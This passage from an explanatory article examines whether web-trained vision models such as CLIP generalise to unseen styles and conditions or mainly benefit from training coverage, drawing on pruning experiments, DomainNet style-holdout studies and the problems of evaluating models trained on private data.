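This removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The expected score for networks trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy is about 14%. By the measure above, CLIP kept 85% of its advantage without the closest matches. This is the strongest evidence against the view that web-trained models succeed mainly because they have seen near-copies of the test images.

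For ObjectNet, the same procedure removed only 266,025 pictures, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 43.7%, so close matches weren't the source of that model's score. But with so few pictures removed, the result is weak evidence of how CLIP would do without any unusual poses in its training.

### Removing a whole style

Deleting the sketches that most resemble the test images still leaves many others. In a follow-up study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions, such as drawings and paintings, still made up at least 6.4% of the collection they had pruned against all six test sets. They therefore tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers on most of them to recognise natural photographs and renditions, and used the classifiers to select 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs.

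The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models trained on 57 million pictures each. The team had removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The model trained only on photographs was slightly better than the random-web model at recognising photographs, but less than half as accurate as that model on renditions. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions made it more accurate on renditions than the random-web model, so the lack of renditions in training was very probably the cause. The ratio between the accuracies of the photograph-only and random-web models stayed much the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests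 that collecting more photographs would not have solved the problem.

Still, 17.8% is far above chance, since each test set has at least about a hundred categories. Some of that accuracy may come from mistakes in the filter, which the team set to be right 98% of the time. A 2% error rate would mean that over a million of the 57 million pictures were not ordinary photographs. But the team also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models evidently learn something about drawings from photographs, but not enough to make training on drawings unnecessary.

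Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, studied what would help a model that has never seen a sketch of a dog to recognise one. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every category, plus other pictures from DomainNet, which contains images in several styles. They then tested the models on sketches of categories that most of them had never seen sketched.

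| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other categories on the answer list | 19.2 |
| Sketches of categories not on the answer list | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other categories on the list | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of categories not on the list | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches including the tested categories | 44.3 |

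Training on paintings, clip art and other styles, but no DomainNet sketches, closed 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and full training. Adding sketches of objects outside the answer list closed 70% of the gap. Those sketches came from a different collection, so their greater variety may account for some of the gain.

Training on sketches of other categories on the answer list slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of objects, the sketch style itself is evidence for those objects, and the model will tend to choose one of them when shown a sketch of anything else. This is the same problem as with the coloured digits, except that the misleading cue is style rather than colour.

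The worst result was for "quickdraw", DomainNet's very rough line drawings. A model trained on quickdraw pictures of some categories got 50.7% right for those categories and 1.7% for the others, although it had seen the others in every other style. Removing style names from the captions didn't help. When Kempf and colleagues traced which units the model used, they found less overlap between quickdraw and the other styles than among the other styles. The model seems to have learned to recognise quickdraw pictures partly separately from the other styles, and what it learned didn't carry over to categories it had never seen drawn that way.

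Kempf and colleagues think their results may explain why the 2023 pruning did so little harm, though they note that other causes are possible. The pruned collection still had sketches of other objects and photographs of the tested ones, and a model can partly combine the two. Their training sets were small, with roughly half a million to ten million pictures, and neither they nor Mayilvahanan and colleagues withheld a kind of light, a colour or a pose. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern for other conditions, but nobody can infer how much accuracy a model would lose at night from how much it loses on drawings.

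### Is coverage a poor way to learn?

Coverage alone can't explain how a model handles many conditions at once. With ten conditions and five settings of each, there are about 9.8 million combinations per category. Two billion pictures spread evenly over 1,000 categories would provide only 2 million per category, so most combinations would be missing. A model that was accurate on all of them would have to apply what it had learned from some combinations to others it had never seen.

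Training on some image alterations can also improve recognition under others. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained with a method called SimCLR were unusually good at recognising pictures with added noise, although the training images had been altered only by cropping, flipping, colour distortion and blur. Ordinary networks trained with the same alterations did equally well, so the alterations explain the gain better than the training method does.

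But the networks of a few years ago did not handle combinations of changes well. In Abbas and Deny's tests, a network's accuracy under combined changes was roughly the product of its accuracies under each change alone. If that held for ten changes, a network that was 90% accurate under each would be right only 35% of the time under all ten.

The best defence of coverage is that a model may have no other way to learn which features are irrelevant. A single red digit doesn't show whether its label depends on its colour or its shape. Colour helps to identify a lemon but not a truck, and a model can learn this only from lemons and trucks of various colours. On this view, a model learns that light is irrelevant to being a mug by training on mugs in many kinds of light, and it would be odd to count that against the model. Madan and colleagues' experiment supports this, because training on more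 pairings improved accuracy on pairings that the network had never seen.

Coverage seems to cause abstraction, but this explanation leaves open how much abstraction a given amount of coverage produces. The withheld-style experiments suggest that it produces some, but that a large gap can remain.

Learning this way also takes a lot of data. In *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell dog breeds apart, with and without the background. The background was essentially unrelated to the breed, so it offered no shortcut, but networks trained with it still needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Learning to ignore the background took more examples than learning to handle changes in the dog's size and position.

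Some conditions are also harder to cover than others. A developer can darken or recolour millions of existing photographs. Abbas and Deny note that unusual poses would require either a huge number of new photographs or a very large library of good 3D models. Simply collecting more pictures may not help. In their tests, networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures did no better on unusual poses than one trained on 300 million pictures with heavy editing that included rotations, although the networks differed in other ways too.

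Whether a model has learned the category or only covered more conditions matters when it is used in conditions that nobody thought to include in training, such as a new kind of street lamp or a truck lying on its side. If the model relies mainly on coverage, its scores on familiar conditions are a poor guide to its accuracy in new ones. For an operator who uses a model that already works at dusk, it makes no difference whether the model generalised to dusk or was trained on it.

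### Models with undisclosed training data

All the experiments above require control over the training pictures. Researchers could search LAION, delete part of it and retrain CLIP, but the 2023 study still left millions of renditions in place, and finding them took thousands of hand-labelled pictures and classifiers built for the task. If a company keeps its training data private, outsiders can't search it or retrain the model without part of it.

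Taking new photographs ensures that the test pictures themselves were not in the training data, but similar pictures of the same objects in the same light may have been. This is one reason Gemini 1.5's near-human score on rotated objects is hard to interpret. A tester could invent a condition that seems unlikely to appear on the web, but couldn't check that a private training set of billions of pictures lacks it.

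Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a commercial model can't name a truck at dusk that people recognise easily, it lacks semantic generalisation in that condition, whatever its training data contained. If it names the truck, only someone with access to the training data can check whether dusk was a new condition for it.
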